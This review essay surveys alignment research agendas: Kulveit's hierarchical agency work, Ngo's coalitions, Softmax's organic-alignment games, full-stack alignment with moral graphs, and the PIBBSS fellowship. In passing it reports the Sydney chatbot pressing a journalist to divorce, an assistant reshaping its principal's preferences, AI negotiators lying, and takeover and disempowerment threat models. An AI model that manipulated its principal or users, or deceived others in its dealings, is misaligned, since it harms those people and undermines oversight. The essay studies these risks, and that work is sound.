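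Kulveit's example of this is a cult. Its members approve of what they are doing, so their goals match the cult's almost perfectly. If alignment were only about comparing goals, a cult would be better aligned than a happy family that argues about holidays. The cult seems wrong because it got this match by changing its members.

In May 2024 Kulveit told the interviewer Filan, in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, why existing theories can't express this well:

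| Theory | What it describes | What Kulveit finds missing |
|---|---|---|
| Social choice theory | How members' preferences combine into a group decision | The result is a decision, not an agent with aims for its members |
| Markets | How traders and the market influence each other | Traders interact only through bids, and weak ones can lose out |
| Cartesian frames | Different ways to divide a world into an agent and its environment | The agents have no goals |
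| Active inference | How prediction could produce both perception and action | The mathematics is unfinished, especially for composite agents |

Kulveit has the most hope for active inference, a theory from neuroscience that says the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the errors in those predictions. Someone who predicts that they will be holding a cup, but isn't holding one, can either change the prediction or pick up the cup. Some predictions, such as normal body temperature, hardly change, so they work like goals. This is close to how cybernetics describes a thermostat, except that the target is treated as a belief. A company could then "predict" that its staff will be loyal and act to make that true. But Kulveit told Filan, "I would not claim we are there yet".

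### When the principal disagrees with itself

The group's second line of work concerns principals who want conflicting things. It models a principal H as several parts that share one picture of the world but have their own wants. A procedure Σ, such as voting, combines these wants into a decision. An alignment method takes H as input and should produce an AI system aligned with H.

Suppose a person has a free evening and three parts that rank the options differently:

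| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious part | Work | Exercise | Rest |
| Healthy part | Exercise | Rest | Work |
| Tired part | Rest | Work | Exercise |

Two of the three parts prefer work to exercise, two prefer exercise to rest, and two prefer rest to work. Whichever option an AI assistant picks, a majority of the parts would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles among voters in 1785.

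The winner of a two-round vote depends on which options are compared first. If the parts first choose between work and exercise, work wins and then loses to rest. If they start with exercise and rest, exercise wins and then loses to work. Giving 2 points for a first choice and 1 for a second produces a tie, with 3 points for each option. If the ambitious part cares twice as much and its points count double, work gets 5, exercise 4 and rest 3. But there is no agreed unit for comparing how much two parts of a person care.

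So the assistant has to choose a Σ, and the rankings don't determine which one. It could copy the procedure the person uses, but that procedure might be bad, such as always giving in to the ambitious part. It could instead look for a procedure the person would approve of after reflection, which might lead to a different plan for the evening.

Cycles like this are fairly rare: if each part ranked the options at random, only 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6%, would produce one. Reasonable procedures can disagree even without a cycle. If three parts rank work first, exercise second and rest third, and two others rank exercise first, rest second and work third, work wins every majority vote. But exercise wins by 7 points to 6 if each first place earns two points and each second place earns one.

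An assistant could also make its job easier by changing the person. If it persuaded the tired part to adopt the ambitious part's ranking, work would win every vote and the conflict would disappear. The founders thought that an apparently well-aligned AI would probably have a reason to make its principal more consistent, and that this pressure on people could be dangerous.

Kulveit sees a similar conflict in the behaviour of Sydney, the persona of an early Microsoft chatbot that tried to convince a New York Times journalist to get divorced. He doesn't dispute the common view that this was blatant misalignment, but he points out that the chatbot gave the journalist a very good story and that Microsoft wanted it to be engaging. Almost any behaviour is aligned with something in this sense. Developers therefore have a good reason to state how a model should resolve conflicts, but they can do so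 without a general theory, for example by ranking the company's instructions above the user's.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, rejected the group's approach soon after its launch. He thought the interface between developers and one very capable AI was far harder and more lethal than all the others. He also thought it needed different skills, because keeping code away from spies or persuading a government has almost nothing in common with building an AI that doesn't kill everyone. In his view, nobody had a workable plan for building such an AI. He concluded that drawing all the interfaces in one diagram makes progress on easier problems look like progress on the hard one. He didn't object to work on AI governance, provided people were frank about its limits.

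Kulveit replied that their disagreement probably came from different views of how AI will develop. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI capabilities mostly grow gradually, and good monitoring can often reveal a sudden change in time to slow down.
2. No single AI system therefore becomes stronger than the rest of the world, which will resist a takeover.
3. Before AI becomes dangerous enough to kill everyone, it will already have changed politics, institutions and research on alignment.
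4. The way these institutions and many AI systems deal with each other will therefore affect whether anyone solves the technical problem.

The step from gradual growth to a balance of power is the weakest. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of its rivals and capability on some scale grows smoothly. If capability doubles every year, the leading system is 19% more capable than its nearest rival. If it doubles every month, the leading system is eight times as capable. One reader made the related point that Kulveit had combined several separate assumptions, including slow progress and the possibility of AI that is too weak to be dangerous but strong enough to help with alignment research.

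Kulveit has a better argument that doesn't depend on a balance of power. He asked whether it matters if 300 or 30,000 people work on technical alignment. If it does, politics affects the technical problem, because governments and public opinion influence how many people work on it and what they do.

Kulveit was right that AI would do a lot of joint work before it became overwhelmingly powerful. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe teams of AI agents that already collaborate on complex tasks. But Yudkowsky was worried about much more capable systems, so this doesn't refute him.

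Even if Kulveit is right about all four steps, they don't fully support the group's goal of one theory of agents at every scale. Problems can interact without having anything in common. The price of steel affects how engineers build bridges, but nobody needs one theory of both. Strong interaction between AI and politics is a reason for AI researchers to work with political scientists. Justifying a shared theory would also require evidence that states and AI systems behave alike as composite agents.

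### What economists already study

Another reader pointed out that economists have studied vertical relationships for decades. Organisational economics covers how a firm deals with its managers, employees and contractors, and much of it uses game theory. The field's many unsolved problems suggested to the reader that work remains and that simple solutions are hard to find.

The Prague group acknowledged in its launch statement that economics, sociology, political science and evolutionary biology offer partial answers. It is also looking for something that principal-agent models don't provide, since they seldom treat the firm as an agent with aims of its own. Still, economists had plenty of data on firms and a strong incentive to find simple laws. Their difficulties should make a funder think it less likely that a few people in Prague will find laws that also hold for cells, minds and AI systems.

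### What the Prague group has produced

When it launched, the group was fully funded and planned longer papers on its main ideas within months. Progress on the central idea was slow. Kulveit wrote in *Hierarchical Agency* that several attempts at an introduction had stayed in "perpetual draft form", so he tried explaining hierarchical agency to Claude. He said the idea still lacked a good formalism.

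Kulveit told Filan that the group had five researchers in 2024. He called the search for a formalism "a bit of a moonshot" and said that the group spent most of its time on models of agents with limited reasoning power and on experiments with language models. In one experiment, AI assistants negotiate over a car on behalf of a buyer and a seller. An assistant trained to be helpful may be too helpful to the other side and accept a claim that the deal is too good to miss. These experiments give quick results and need only ordinary paid access to a model.

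The group's best-known work is probably "Gradual Disempowerment", which Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors published in January 2025. They argue that people could lose control of their future even if no AI tries to seize power. States, economies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. A government funded by income tax needs healthy and educated workers, and a company needs staff and customers. As AI takes over more of this work, institutions depend less on people, and people lose bargaining power. The effects can spread beyond the economy, because a company that no longer needs many workers can still use its wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

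Kulveit had given an early version of this argument to Filan, using countries rich in oil or diamonds. A state that relies on oil revenue needs its citizens less, so it tends to be less democratic. Filan replied that Norway has a lot of oil and Australia has huge mines, yet both are democracies. Kulveit answered that such countries usually had good institutions before the money arrived, and that his theory predicts only a tendency.

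That answer makes the prediction harder to test. But if good institutions protect people when they come first, governments should strengthen them before AI replaces much human work. The argument does try to apply political science to AI, but it doesn't use a vertical game theory, and an expert on oil states could have made most of it.

Members of the group also helped write a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on how language models choose between products, research papers and films based on written descriptions. The models favoured descriptions by other language models more often than people did. This preference would matter if AI systems did much of the buying and hiring, and again the researchers didn't need a general formalism to find it.

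No one appears to have since produced a theory that meets Kulveit's requirements. Computer scientists who want to build on the idea of an agent face a similar gap. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats as an open question what must be preserved, such as authority, budget and accountability, when one agent delegates a goal to another.

One commenter on the conversation with Claude doubted that mathematics was the right tool, since in economics, politics and psychology formal models cover parts of a system and researchers combine many tools to understand the whole. Kulveit answered that alignment is different because people need to specify how an AI's values may change, and a mathematical specification is more likely to hold up as the AI gets smarter. Kulveit's answer is a good reason to want a formalism, but it doesn't make finding one easier.

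Kulveit compares his project to game theory and Shannon's theory of information, both of which gave exact form to ideas that had seemed too vague for mathematics. But Shannon succeeded by leaving out meaning, and John von Neumann's first major theorem in game theory, from 1928, covered only two-player games with exactly opposed interests. The Prague group instead started with a list of everything the theory should express, including loyalty and kindness. The group might have a better chance with a much smaller problem, such as one company with two employees whose goals it can alter at a cost.

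### Ngo's coalitions

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, is also looking for what he calls a scale-free theory of intelligent agency. In a 2025 sketch, he describes an agent as a coalition whose members have their own goals and beliefs. The coalition needs a way to make decisions that gives its members no reason to misreport what they want. Adding up points doesn't meet this requirement, because the ambitious part in the earlier example can get its way by claiming to care twice as much.

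In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem that helps show how hard this is. If at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order, then any voting rule that doesn't use chance either makes one voter a dictator or sometimes lets someone gain by misreporting their preferences. A theory of coalitions therefore has to restrict what members can want, use lotteries, or give members something like money to bid with. Each approach fits some systems better than others. Employees can receive side payments, for example, but it isn't clear what would count as money between two parts of a mind.

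A more basic objection is that a theory of how agents tend to be organised doesn't establish what anyone should aim for. A reader raised this after Ngo linked to the theory in a separate list of policy ideas, apparently to support a choice of values for AI. Ngo replied that he had included the link by mistake, so the objection doesn't apply to him, but it does apply to anyone who draws that inference. Such a theory could help by showing which arrangements will last, since there is little point in aiming for one that soon collapses. But if a cult and a loving family are both stable, the theory gives no reason to prefer either.

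### Softmax and organic alignment

The company Softmax comes closer than Ngo to drawing its aims from nature. Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch who was very briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, founded it with Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin. *Align to flourish* sets out Softmax's mission to study "organic alignment" as an empirical science. Organic alignment occurs when individuals who depend on each other come to share the goal of the group's flourishing. The main example is the body, where liver and muscle cells do different things from day to day but both keep the organism healthy.

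Softmax contrasts organic alignment with hierarchical alignment, in which an AI obeys a person or a set of rules. The company argues that obedience works well only while the person or the rules are right, and that they are more likely to be wrong when the AI is smarter. An organically aligned AI should instead get better at aligning itself as it gets smarter.

The biological evidence for this is weak. Evolution produced bodies without a designer, but it can't design from the top down, so its success doesn't show that top-down design works worse. The body is also a troubling model for the people who would be parts of such a system. It destroys billions of its own cells every day for the good of the whole, which looks more like Kulveit's cult than a partnership.

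Shear accepts that organic alignment can fail too. He compares its failures to cancer and those of hierarchical alignment to coups. A group of AI systems would therefore need something like an immune system to stop members that turn against it. One critic replied that this works only if defence is not much harder than attack. A cancer usually takes years to kill, which gives the body many chances to stop it, but an AI system that can copy itself may not leave that much time.

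### What Softmax has built

Softmax originally planned to train small agents by trial and error in simple game worlds until they could align with each other in small groups. Successful groups would act as larger agents, which would learn to form groups of their own, and so on up to systems that could align with people. This programme is much more testable than a search for equations, and the agents could fail at every stage.

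Softmax's *The Alignment League Benchmark* explains how the company measures progress. It assigns agents to teams at random and looks for those whose teams do better than others. Suppose four agents play in pairs, and the pairs get these scores:

| Pair | A and B | C and D | A and C | B and D | A and D | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 8 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

A's teams average 7 points and D's average 5, so A is the better teammate. In the first game, *Cogs vs Clips*, agents gather resources and defend a colony together. They can communicate only by moving and showing simple symbols, so they have to guess what their teammates intend.

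A high score doesn't necessarily show alignment, though, because A might gather resources faster than D. Softmax could partly separate skill from teamwork by also testing each agent with partners that do nothing. The score also ignores any harm to people outside the team. The company says later games will include people and will test whether agents can develop shared goals and values.

Softmax has since moved towards competition. Its *CoGames* listed only *Cogs vs Clips* in April 2026. By August, Softmax's *Division standings* included a version of the board game Catan and a game in which language models negotiate, give each other tokens and vote for a leader who taxes everyone. In both games each player tries to beat the others, so the games reward cooperation only while it helps a player win. Critics of organic alignment had worried from the start that agents would learn to cooperate only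 when it benefits them.

By November 2026, Softmax's *Train, eval, test, repeat* was inviting the public to build new games and enter AI coding agents in its leagues. These agents can run on commercial models such as Claude, so the project has moved somewhat away from growing aligned agents from small beginnings.

The company has also studied how language models reason about cooperation. *Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026) discusses a popular online poll in which everyone presses a red or blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone lives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red live. Pressing red guarantees survival, but if 49 people out of 100 press blue, those 49 die when two more blue presses would have saved everyone.

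Models that answered quickly often chose blue, but when they reasoned at length they more often chose red, usually because red is safe whatever others do. Agarwal warns that small changes in wording can change the answers, so the pattern is only suggestive. He thinks it may come from training on mathematics and code, where a model looks for the best answer to a fixed problem. He proposes training models among other agents, in settings where reputation and trust have real consequences. He admits this could also make them better at hiding their motives and betraying each other.

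Softmax has published little that would let outsiders judge its approach. Its *Essays and research* lists eight pieces from March 2025 to October 2026, and none appears to report results from its simulations. The most useful result would compare two copies of one language model, one trained in the leagues and the other trained for equally long on ordinary tasks. Researchers could then put both in the situation that worries Shen and colleagues, where a team of individually well-behaved agents may do something unethical or illegal together. If the copy from the leagues were more willing to object, that would be evidence that models learn more from social games than how to win them.

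Lack of staff doesn't explain the lack of results. Softmax's *Who we are* listed two founders and 21 employees in November 2026, some of them in operations and design. Goldstein had moved to the board, which also includes a venture investor. Softmax alone therefore had more staff than Arb Research had estimated for the whole *Aligning what?* agenda a year earlier, so either the company has grown or the estimate left out most of its staff.

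Softmax hasn't disclosed how much money it has, but it says it is supported by a small group of individuals and organisations. TBPN Digest's *Twitch co-founder Emmett Shear's new AI safety startup Softmax* (2025) reported that the company had no near-term business model and compared its approach to drug research, where discovery comes first. An outside funder would probably add little by paying for more games. Since the software behind *Cogs vs Clips* is open source, the same money could pay an independent group to test whether what agents learn there carries over to anything else.

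## Full-stack alignment

The Prague group and Softmax ask how small agents combine into larger ones, but full-stack alignment, another project on Arb Research's list, starts from what people value. Its members want to align both AI systems and the institutions that build, use and regulate them with people's values, at roughly the same time. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, December 2025) makes the case for this and calls for "a coordinated research program". The paper has 33 authors, most of them at universities. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a small non-profit that Joe Edelman co-founded, coordinates the work.

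The argument for full-stack alignment starts with an AI that does exactly what its operator wants. A trading bot might obey the letter of every financial regulation and still exploit gaps in the rules to help its owner at other people's expense. Making the bot more obedient to its owner wouldn't help, because the harm falls on people it was never supposed to serve.

Institutions, in turn, often have poor information about what people want. Suppose a social media user wants meaningful connection with others. The recommender system that chooses posts can't observe connection, so it measures engagement, such as clicks. The company that owns the system counts daily active users, and its investors look at quarterly revenue. Each measure is a proxy for the one before, and revenue doesn't distinguish a user who made a friend from one who couldn't stop scrolling.

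Edelman and colleagues blame three things for this. Incentives at one level distort values at another. Shared goals become hard to express, as when a debate about schools covers test scores but not what kind of citizens schools should produce. And laws take years to change, much longer than technology does. They think better records of people's values would help with all three, by giving AI systems, markets and governments "a common language for values". This is a claim about tools, since one way of recording values would have to work in a chatbot, a contract and a regulator's office.

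### Three ways to record values

Edelman and colleagues compare three approaches. The table applies them to the question of how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion.

| Approach | What it records | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Which option people choose or rank higher | "Recommend keeping the baby" above "recommend abortion" | Leaves out the reasons, so an addiction looks like a value |
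| Free text | Whatever people write | "Pro-choice" or "follow Biblical teachings" | Lets in slogans, and readers interpret it differently |
| Thick models of value | Criteria or reasons in a set format | Look for chances to consult trusted mentors with more life experience | Still mostly theoretical, with few implementations |

Markets, elections and training on ratings all use preferences, whereas the principles AI companies write for their models are free text. Edelman and colleagues object that a principle such as "be helpful" leaves too much open. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the model could help by giving them, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas.

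"Thick" is a term from philosophy. As Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, explains, "bad" only judges an act, while "cruel" also describes it. Edelman and colleagues set three requirements for a thick model:

- It should separate values from addictions, fads and outside pressure.
- It should represent shared norms and public goods as well as individual wants.
- It should guide decisions in situations that nobody had in mind when recording the values.

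One candidate, developed by Tan Zhi-Xuan of MIT, is a method for identifying norms. Edelman describes it in an October 2025 interview on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 325*). An AI watches how people behave, works out their goals, and then looks for moments when they set those goals aside. For example, a driver in a hurry who waits at a red light on an empty road is probably following a norm.

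AI may not need such structures. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) concede that a vague instruction might work, because a model could fill in the details from its own idea of what is good or wise. They object that nobody could then check which values the model was using.

### The moral graph experiment

Klingefjord and colleagues also ran the main experiment on thick models, with support from OpenAI. They recruited 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and politics. Each chose one of three questions that a chatbot might get: the one about abortion, one from a parent whose son won't do his homework, or one about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

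GPT-4 then interviewed participants about what they would pay attention to when answering, and recorded only the criteria they valued for their own sake. If someone is choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend, "it is open" is merely practical, but "it is intimate enough for a real conversation" counts as a value. About 97% of participants put a value into words in this format.

Next, participants read three stories in which someone moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. If most people said yes, the researchers linked the two values. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 links.

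To find the wisest values, they used PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. Suppose people judge A wiser than five other values, and D wiser than A. By direct wins, A leads D five to one. PageRank passes A's score on to D, so D comes first. This assumes that a value wiser than A is also wiser than the values A beat.

About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value ended up in a fair place. The process scored higher on the survey questions than an existing method in which people vote on each other's written statements. In the abortion case, women with experience of the decision expressed one value most often. That value rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly when the researchers counted direct votes.

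People liked the process, but there is less evidence that it finds wise values. GPT-4 wrote the stories and was told to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and the researchers don't know how much a convincing story can sway people. Participants saw only their own value and two neighbours when they judged whether its place was fair.

The evidence that values carry over to new situations is also weaker than it looks. Participants were about as likely to pick values from other questions (38.3%) as from their own (38.2%). But the researchers only showed values similar to the participant's own, so those from other questions were already likely to fit.

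Klingefjord and colleagues did not train a model on the graph, leaving that for later work. No company, market or government took part either, so the experiment can't show that values are preserved on the way from users to investors. *Full-Stack Alignment* says in its abstract that it will "demonstrate this approach in five areas": personal assistants, agents that follow social norms, negotiation, the economy and democratic regulation. But the paper mostly offers proposals, describing what thick models "could" or "might" do in each area.

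### Paying suppliers by results

The economic proposal is the easiest to examine, because the institute has described its parts. An AI "market intermediary" would buy services for many people at once and pay suppliers according to how much those people benefited. Edelman's example is 10,000 people who use Claude for learning. The intermediary would pay Anthropic more than usual if the users learned a lot and less if they didn't.

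The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries* uses car repair to explain the steps:

1. An AI asks drivers what they want from a repair, and later checks whether they got it.
2. It groups drivers with similar needs.
3. Garages bid for a group by naming a floor price, which they get even if a repair fails, and a ceiling price for one that lasts.
4. The intermediary chooses a garage based on the bids and on past results.
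5. A lender or insurer supports the garage until the results are in.

The gap between floor and ceiling is informative. With made-up prices, this is what a garage can expect to earn per car:

| Share of repairs that last | $200 floor, $500 ceiling | $380 floor, $420 ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $470 | $416 |
| 50% | $350 | $400 |

Good garages do better with the wide gap and bad ones with the narrow gap, so their bids help tell them apart before they repair anything. This is a standard remedy for adverse selection. The Full Stack Alignment Task Force's *Full Stack Alignment a Research Plan* calls microeconomics and game theory inadequate for aligning institutions, but this proposal relies on both.

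Airlines already pay some maintenance firms based on whether their aircraft can fly on schedule. That is easy to check, as is whether a car still runs after six months. Personal growth is much harder to measure, and any measure the intermediary pays for becomes a new proxy that suppliers can exploit. One reader of the proposal noted that results can also depend on the customer, since a gym can't make its members exercise.

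The Meaning Alignment Institute planned a pilot with 200 people for summer 2025. *AI-driven market alternatives for a post-AGI world*, its application for $185,000, proposed giving an AI $20,000 to spend on whatever participants would find most meaningful, then comparing the results with participants' ordinary spending. The institute got the money and was looking for testers in August 2025, but its list of posts in April 2026 included no results.

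### Would better records change incentives?

A company that knows exactly what its users value may still have no reason to act on it. A social media firm could learn that half its users regret the hours they spend scrolling and keep its design anyway, because it earns as much advertising revenue from those hours as from any others.

Jim Rutt put a similar case to Edelman in an interview on The Jim Rutt Show. One cereal maker adds sugar, children pester their parents for it, and rivals have to follow or lose sales. Edelman replied that such races look efficient only because sales figures leave out what buyers later regret. He would like to replace both the consumer market and the stock market with mechanisms that respond to people's values, though he acknowledged that Rutt might find this unrealistic.

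With this reply he largely concedes the objection, because the new payment rule would be what changes companies' behavior. A thick model would only help the intermediary decide what to pay for. A supplier that earns more from engagement could refuse the contract. Edelman's team is therefore looking for early users with a lot to gain, which is sensible, but the companies doing the most harm may be the last to join.

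Rutt also expected AI agents to lie to get better deals. Edelman said that many other researchers were already working on vouching and authentication, so his team could concentrate on deals that benefit both sides. Leaving that work to others is risky here, because paying for reported benefits gives suppliers a reason to fake the reports. The team warns in its funding application that a test with 200 people won't include the bad actors who could ruin the system at a larger scale. A successful pilot would therefore provide little evidence about how suppliers would respond to the incentive to fake reports.

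The intermediaries would need oversight too. The Meaning Alignment Institute wants them to be audited non-profits that compete with each other. Edelman names concentration of power and co-option as dangers but doesn't claim to be prepared for them.

Competition may also help users without any thick model. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) found in simulations that competition between AI providers with different biases reliably made users better off, provided that some weighted average of the providers' aims was close to what the user wanted. That condition fails if every provider wants to maximise screen time, because any average of their aims would have the same bias. Social media seems close to this situation, so there is still a case for changing how companies earn money.

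### Who decides what counts as a value?

Edelman and colleagues compare a thick model to a grammar, which limits the form of a sentence but not its message. In practice, though, the form can exclude some messages. Klingefjord and colleagues classify "follow the word of the religious leader" as a rule, not a value. The nearest value in their comparison is helping the person find people with more wisdom and life experience. A believer could reply that the whole point was obedience to God, and that consulting a wise relative would satisfy the new version. For that believer, the translation loses the kind of information the project wants to preserve.

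Edelman's answer is to test the format. It should be able to express values that people already recognise, such as different styles of honesty, and not nonsense such as "purple flamingos". But someone has to choose the values for the test, and they might leave out obedience.

The experiment provides a better answer. Participants generally agreed that their recorded values expressed what they cared about, regardless of how ideological their first messages had been. However, the survey didn't ask them to compare those values with their first messages. A cheap follow-up would show people both side by side and ask which expresses their view better.

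Edelman and colleagues also point out that the alternatives aren't neutral. Economists who want to exclude choices made under addiction have to decide what counts as addiction. I think this is a convincing defence of making judgments openly, but it doesn't settle whose judgments to use.

The agreement about abortion is also narrower than it seems. Participants considered how a chatbot should talk to one girl, not whether abortion should be legal, which is a question a legislature can't avoid. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that some conflicts are about power and that no value will satisfy both sides. For those conflicts, they suggest separate models for different groups or another method, such as voting. A government using their system might therefore end up counting preferences again on the most divisive questions.

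### Later uses and an earlier version

In 2026 other researchers took up these ideas, mostly without testing them. Li, writing for the Technical University of Munich, presents thick values as a promising direction but warns that asking communities to define their own values could worsen inequality, because some communities are much better equipped to do it. Wa Nkongolo (2026), in *Pluralism in AI Governance*, uses full-stack alignment in a framework for comparing AI rules in the European Union and five countries. Neither offers new evidence that one record of values can serve both an AI system and an institution. To test that, researchers could use the same recorded values to guide a chatbot and to set its supplier's pay, then check whether users were better off than with a chatbot guided by ratings and paid for by subscription.

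The idea of treating institutions and AI alike predates this project. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) defines an "alignment system" as one that takes a signal of what people want and chooses actions to bring the future closer to what they want. The definition covers governments and companies as well as AI agents. Konya and colleagues want to create a trusted public signal, build it into powerful institutions, and make sure the most powerful AI systems follow it too.

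Their signal is everyone's considered preferences about possible futures. They therefore agree with Edelman and colleagues about which systems to align, but not about how to record what people want. They also take no firm position on how to combine those preferences into a decision, although the result can depend on the procedure, as it can for the person choosing how to spend an evening. The moral graph includes a method for combining views, but it yields no recommendation when people can't find a value that both sides accept.

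## The PIBBSS fellowship: recruiting natural and social scientists

PIBBSS pays researchers from other disciplines to spend about three months on AI safety, usually with a mentor from the field. PIBBSS stands for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, though the organisation now calls itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt. Nora Ammann, who defended complexity science in the dialogue with Habryka, co-founded it in 2021. Its main aim is to recruit people, whereas the Prague group and the full-stack project want to develop theories and tools. A general framing could attract recruits even if it never leads to a general science.

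When PIBBSS invited applications for its 2023 round, it asked what we can learn from biological and social systems about designing beneficial AI. An ecologist or a political theorist may well have an answer, but would probably skip an advert for neural network research. The organisers are betting that such people know useful things about how brains, insect colonies and markets behave, and that some of them will stay in alignment research.

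Fernando Rosas, a complex systems researcher with more than 125 papers, is the best example of someone put off by the usual framing. In a quote PIBBSS included in a funding application on the donation site Manifund, Rosas describes having seen only vague policy discussions and engineers building bigger models, and having no idea how to start on more fundamental questions until a PIBBSS retreat in March 2024. But this is one person's account, used to support a request for funding, and Rosas joined as an affiliate (a longer post for established researchers), not as a fellow.

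### Selection and mentoring

The fellowship is aimed at people who have a PhD or are working on one. For its latest round, PIBBSS (2026) asked for a CV and a personal statement of 600 to 800 words. Applicants don't need a project of their own, because interviewers help candidates develop one and look for a suitable mentor.

The organisers described how they select fellows in replies to Kidd's *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024). Alumni, mentors and others who know the programme read the applications, and promising candidates write a research proposal. Mentors make the final decisions. Since most mentors are AI alignment researchers, someone with a good idea about courts or ecosystems is unlikely to get in unless an alignment researcher can see a use for it. A few fellows in 2023 worked without a mentor, but the organisers set a high bar for that.

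Fellows have also had reading groups on AI risk, retreats and talks. The organisers have gradually brought them together for longer:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Mentors | 14 | 11 | at least 9 |
| Research experience | Mixed | Mostly late PhD or postdoc | More senior again |
| Shared office | Optional, in Prague | Six weeks in Prague | Three months in London |
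| Mentors' ratings | 8 of 10 called it at least as good a use of their time as the alternative | No figures | 6 of 8 rated the outcome 7 out of 10 or higher |

None of the three published retrospectives gives the number of applicants. The organisers said in 2024 that interest had grown and that they had raised their standards, so that the number who passed the first stage stayed the same.

### 2022: where ideas transferred and where they didn't

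The first 20 fellows included about five philosophers, four physicists or complex systems researchers, four neuroscientists and three biologists. PIBBSS judged that 6 to 10 of the 20 made interesting progress on promising research. It also believed it had made a significant difference to 12, many of whom had known little or nothing about AI risk. Some changed their research or took jobs in the field, but the retrospective doesn't give a number for either.

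The organisers acknowledged that fellows had produced too little that others could read by the end of the summer, partly because those with academic careers tended to aim for papers rather than quicker forum posts. They also said that fellows with little research experience had needed more structure, and that the programme had done badly at attracting theoretical social scientists, such as legal theorists and institutional economists.

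The fellowship's most useful finding is about how well ideas transfer between fields. About half the projects dealt with basic concepts, such as what an agent is or how complex systems adapt, and roughly half of these gained momentum. Decision theorists and cognitive scientists already ask similar questions, so fellows and mentors shared much of their vocabulary.

Another five projects tried to apply fields such as evolutionary biology and statistical mechanics to how machine learning systems are trained and behave. Their progress was more uneven, and mentors were less excited by the results. The projects that went well mostly had fellows who already knew some machine learning. The organisers think nobody yet understands how evolution corresponds to deep learning well enough to apply a specific insight from one to the other. Systems theorists had the same trouble with yeast and dishwashers,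 because knowing that both followed the same curve gave them little insight into what would change it.

The organisers also say that the conceptual work affects AI safety mostly indirectly. So in 2022 the general framing worked best on the questions furthest from a working AI system. This evidence comes from only one cohort, and the organisers and mentors were judging their own programme.

### 2023 and 2024

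The organisers responded by asking the 2023 fellows for three written reports and a public talk. In *Retrospective*, Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić (2024) were considerably happier with the research than they had been the year before. Fellows later taught university courses on AI safety, joined organisations such as Apart, or became PIBBSS affiliates, but Ammann and Nešić don't say how many did each.

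Two of the 2023 projects show what social science can contribute. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed making AI developers strictly liable, meaning that they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. They would also face punitive damages, so that they had to take account of risks too large to insure. Ninell Oldenburg built simulated agents that assume their society has shared rules and infer them, including rules about property, by watching who follows them and who breaks them. Oldenburg developed this into a paper with Tan Zhi-Xuan, whose method for identifying norms also appears in the full-stack programme.

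Oldenburg's project comes close to what a general science would do, because it uses one model to explain both how agents learn rules and how a society maintains them. It would come closer if someone tested the model's predictions on a real institution.

For 2024, PIBBSS reported more publishable work and more projects on current AI systems. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, worked on sparse coding and found that the parts it identifies inside a model don't occur independently, although researchers often assume they do. Agustín Martinez Suñé combined language models with automated planning to give measurable safety guarantees, and got a postdoctoral position as a result. One mentor described a fellow's output as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp" (mechanistic interpretability, the reverse engineering of models). The organisers thought the cohort needed to be closer-knit,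 and that fellows needed more technical help with experiments and more support afterwards. They also regretted cutting the closing retreat to save money.

### What is known about 2025 and 2026

In 2025 PIBBSS tried again to reach social scientists. It reserved up to six places for research on cooperation and named political science, behavioural economics and anthropology among the suitable backgrounds. It also offered $300 to anyone who referred a successful applicant. It doesn't seem to have published a retrospective with the results.

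PIBBSS had supported about 50 fellows before the 2025 round, and by February 2026 PrincInt's home page listed 73 alumni "placed in government, AI safety labs, and universities". This suggests that the 2025 cohort had about 23 fellows and that the 73 includes nearly everyone who ever took part. That total doesn't show how many people moved into AI safety, because a neuroscientist who went back to neuroscience at a university would also count as placed.

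A fifth summer round took place in London in 2026, and the first winter round, with about 20 places, began in Cape Town in November. The Cape Town call mentions political and economic theory, linguistics and media studies as well as the sciences. It is too early to judge either round by what its fellows do next.

### What a fellow costs

Open Philanthropy recommended $239,000 for the fellowship in March 2023. It recommended three more grants in April 2025, and Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) lists their total as $1,686,290, about seven times as much. Both grant descriptions mention parallels between natural and artificial intelligence, but Open Philanthropy categorized the grants as building the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks. It seems to have funded the fellowship at least as much to recruit people as to develop a science of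 alignment.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a further $1,014,000 for PIBBSS from the donor Jaan Tallinn, including a $994,000 matching pledge that he pays only as other donors give. Three panels of evaluators recommended grants in that round. A panel of three people recommended $1,002,000 of the PIBBSS total, and the main panel of six recommended the other $12,000. The three-person panel also recommended almost all of the Prague group's $706,000. Evaluators evidently differ widely in how much this kind of work appeals to them.

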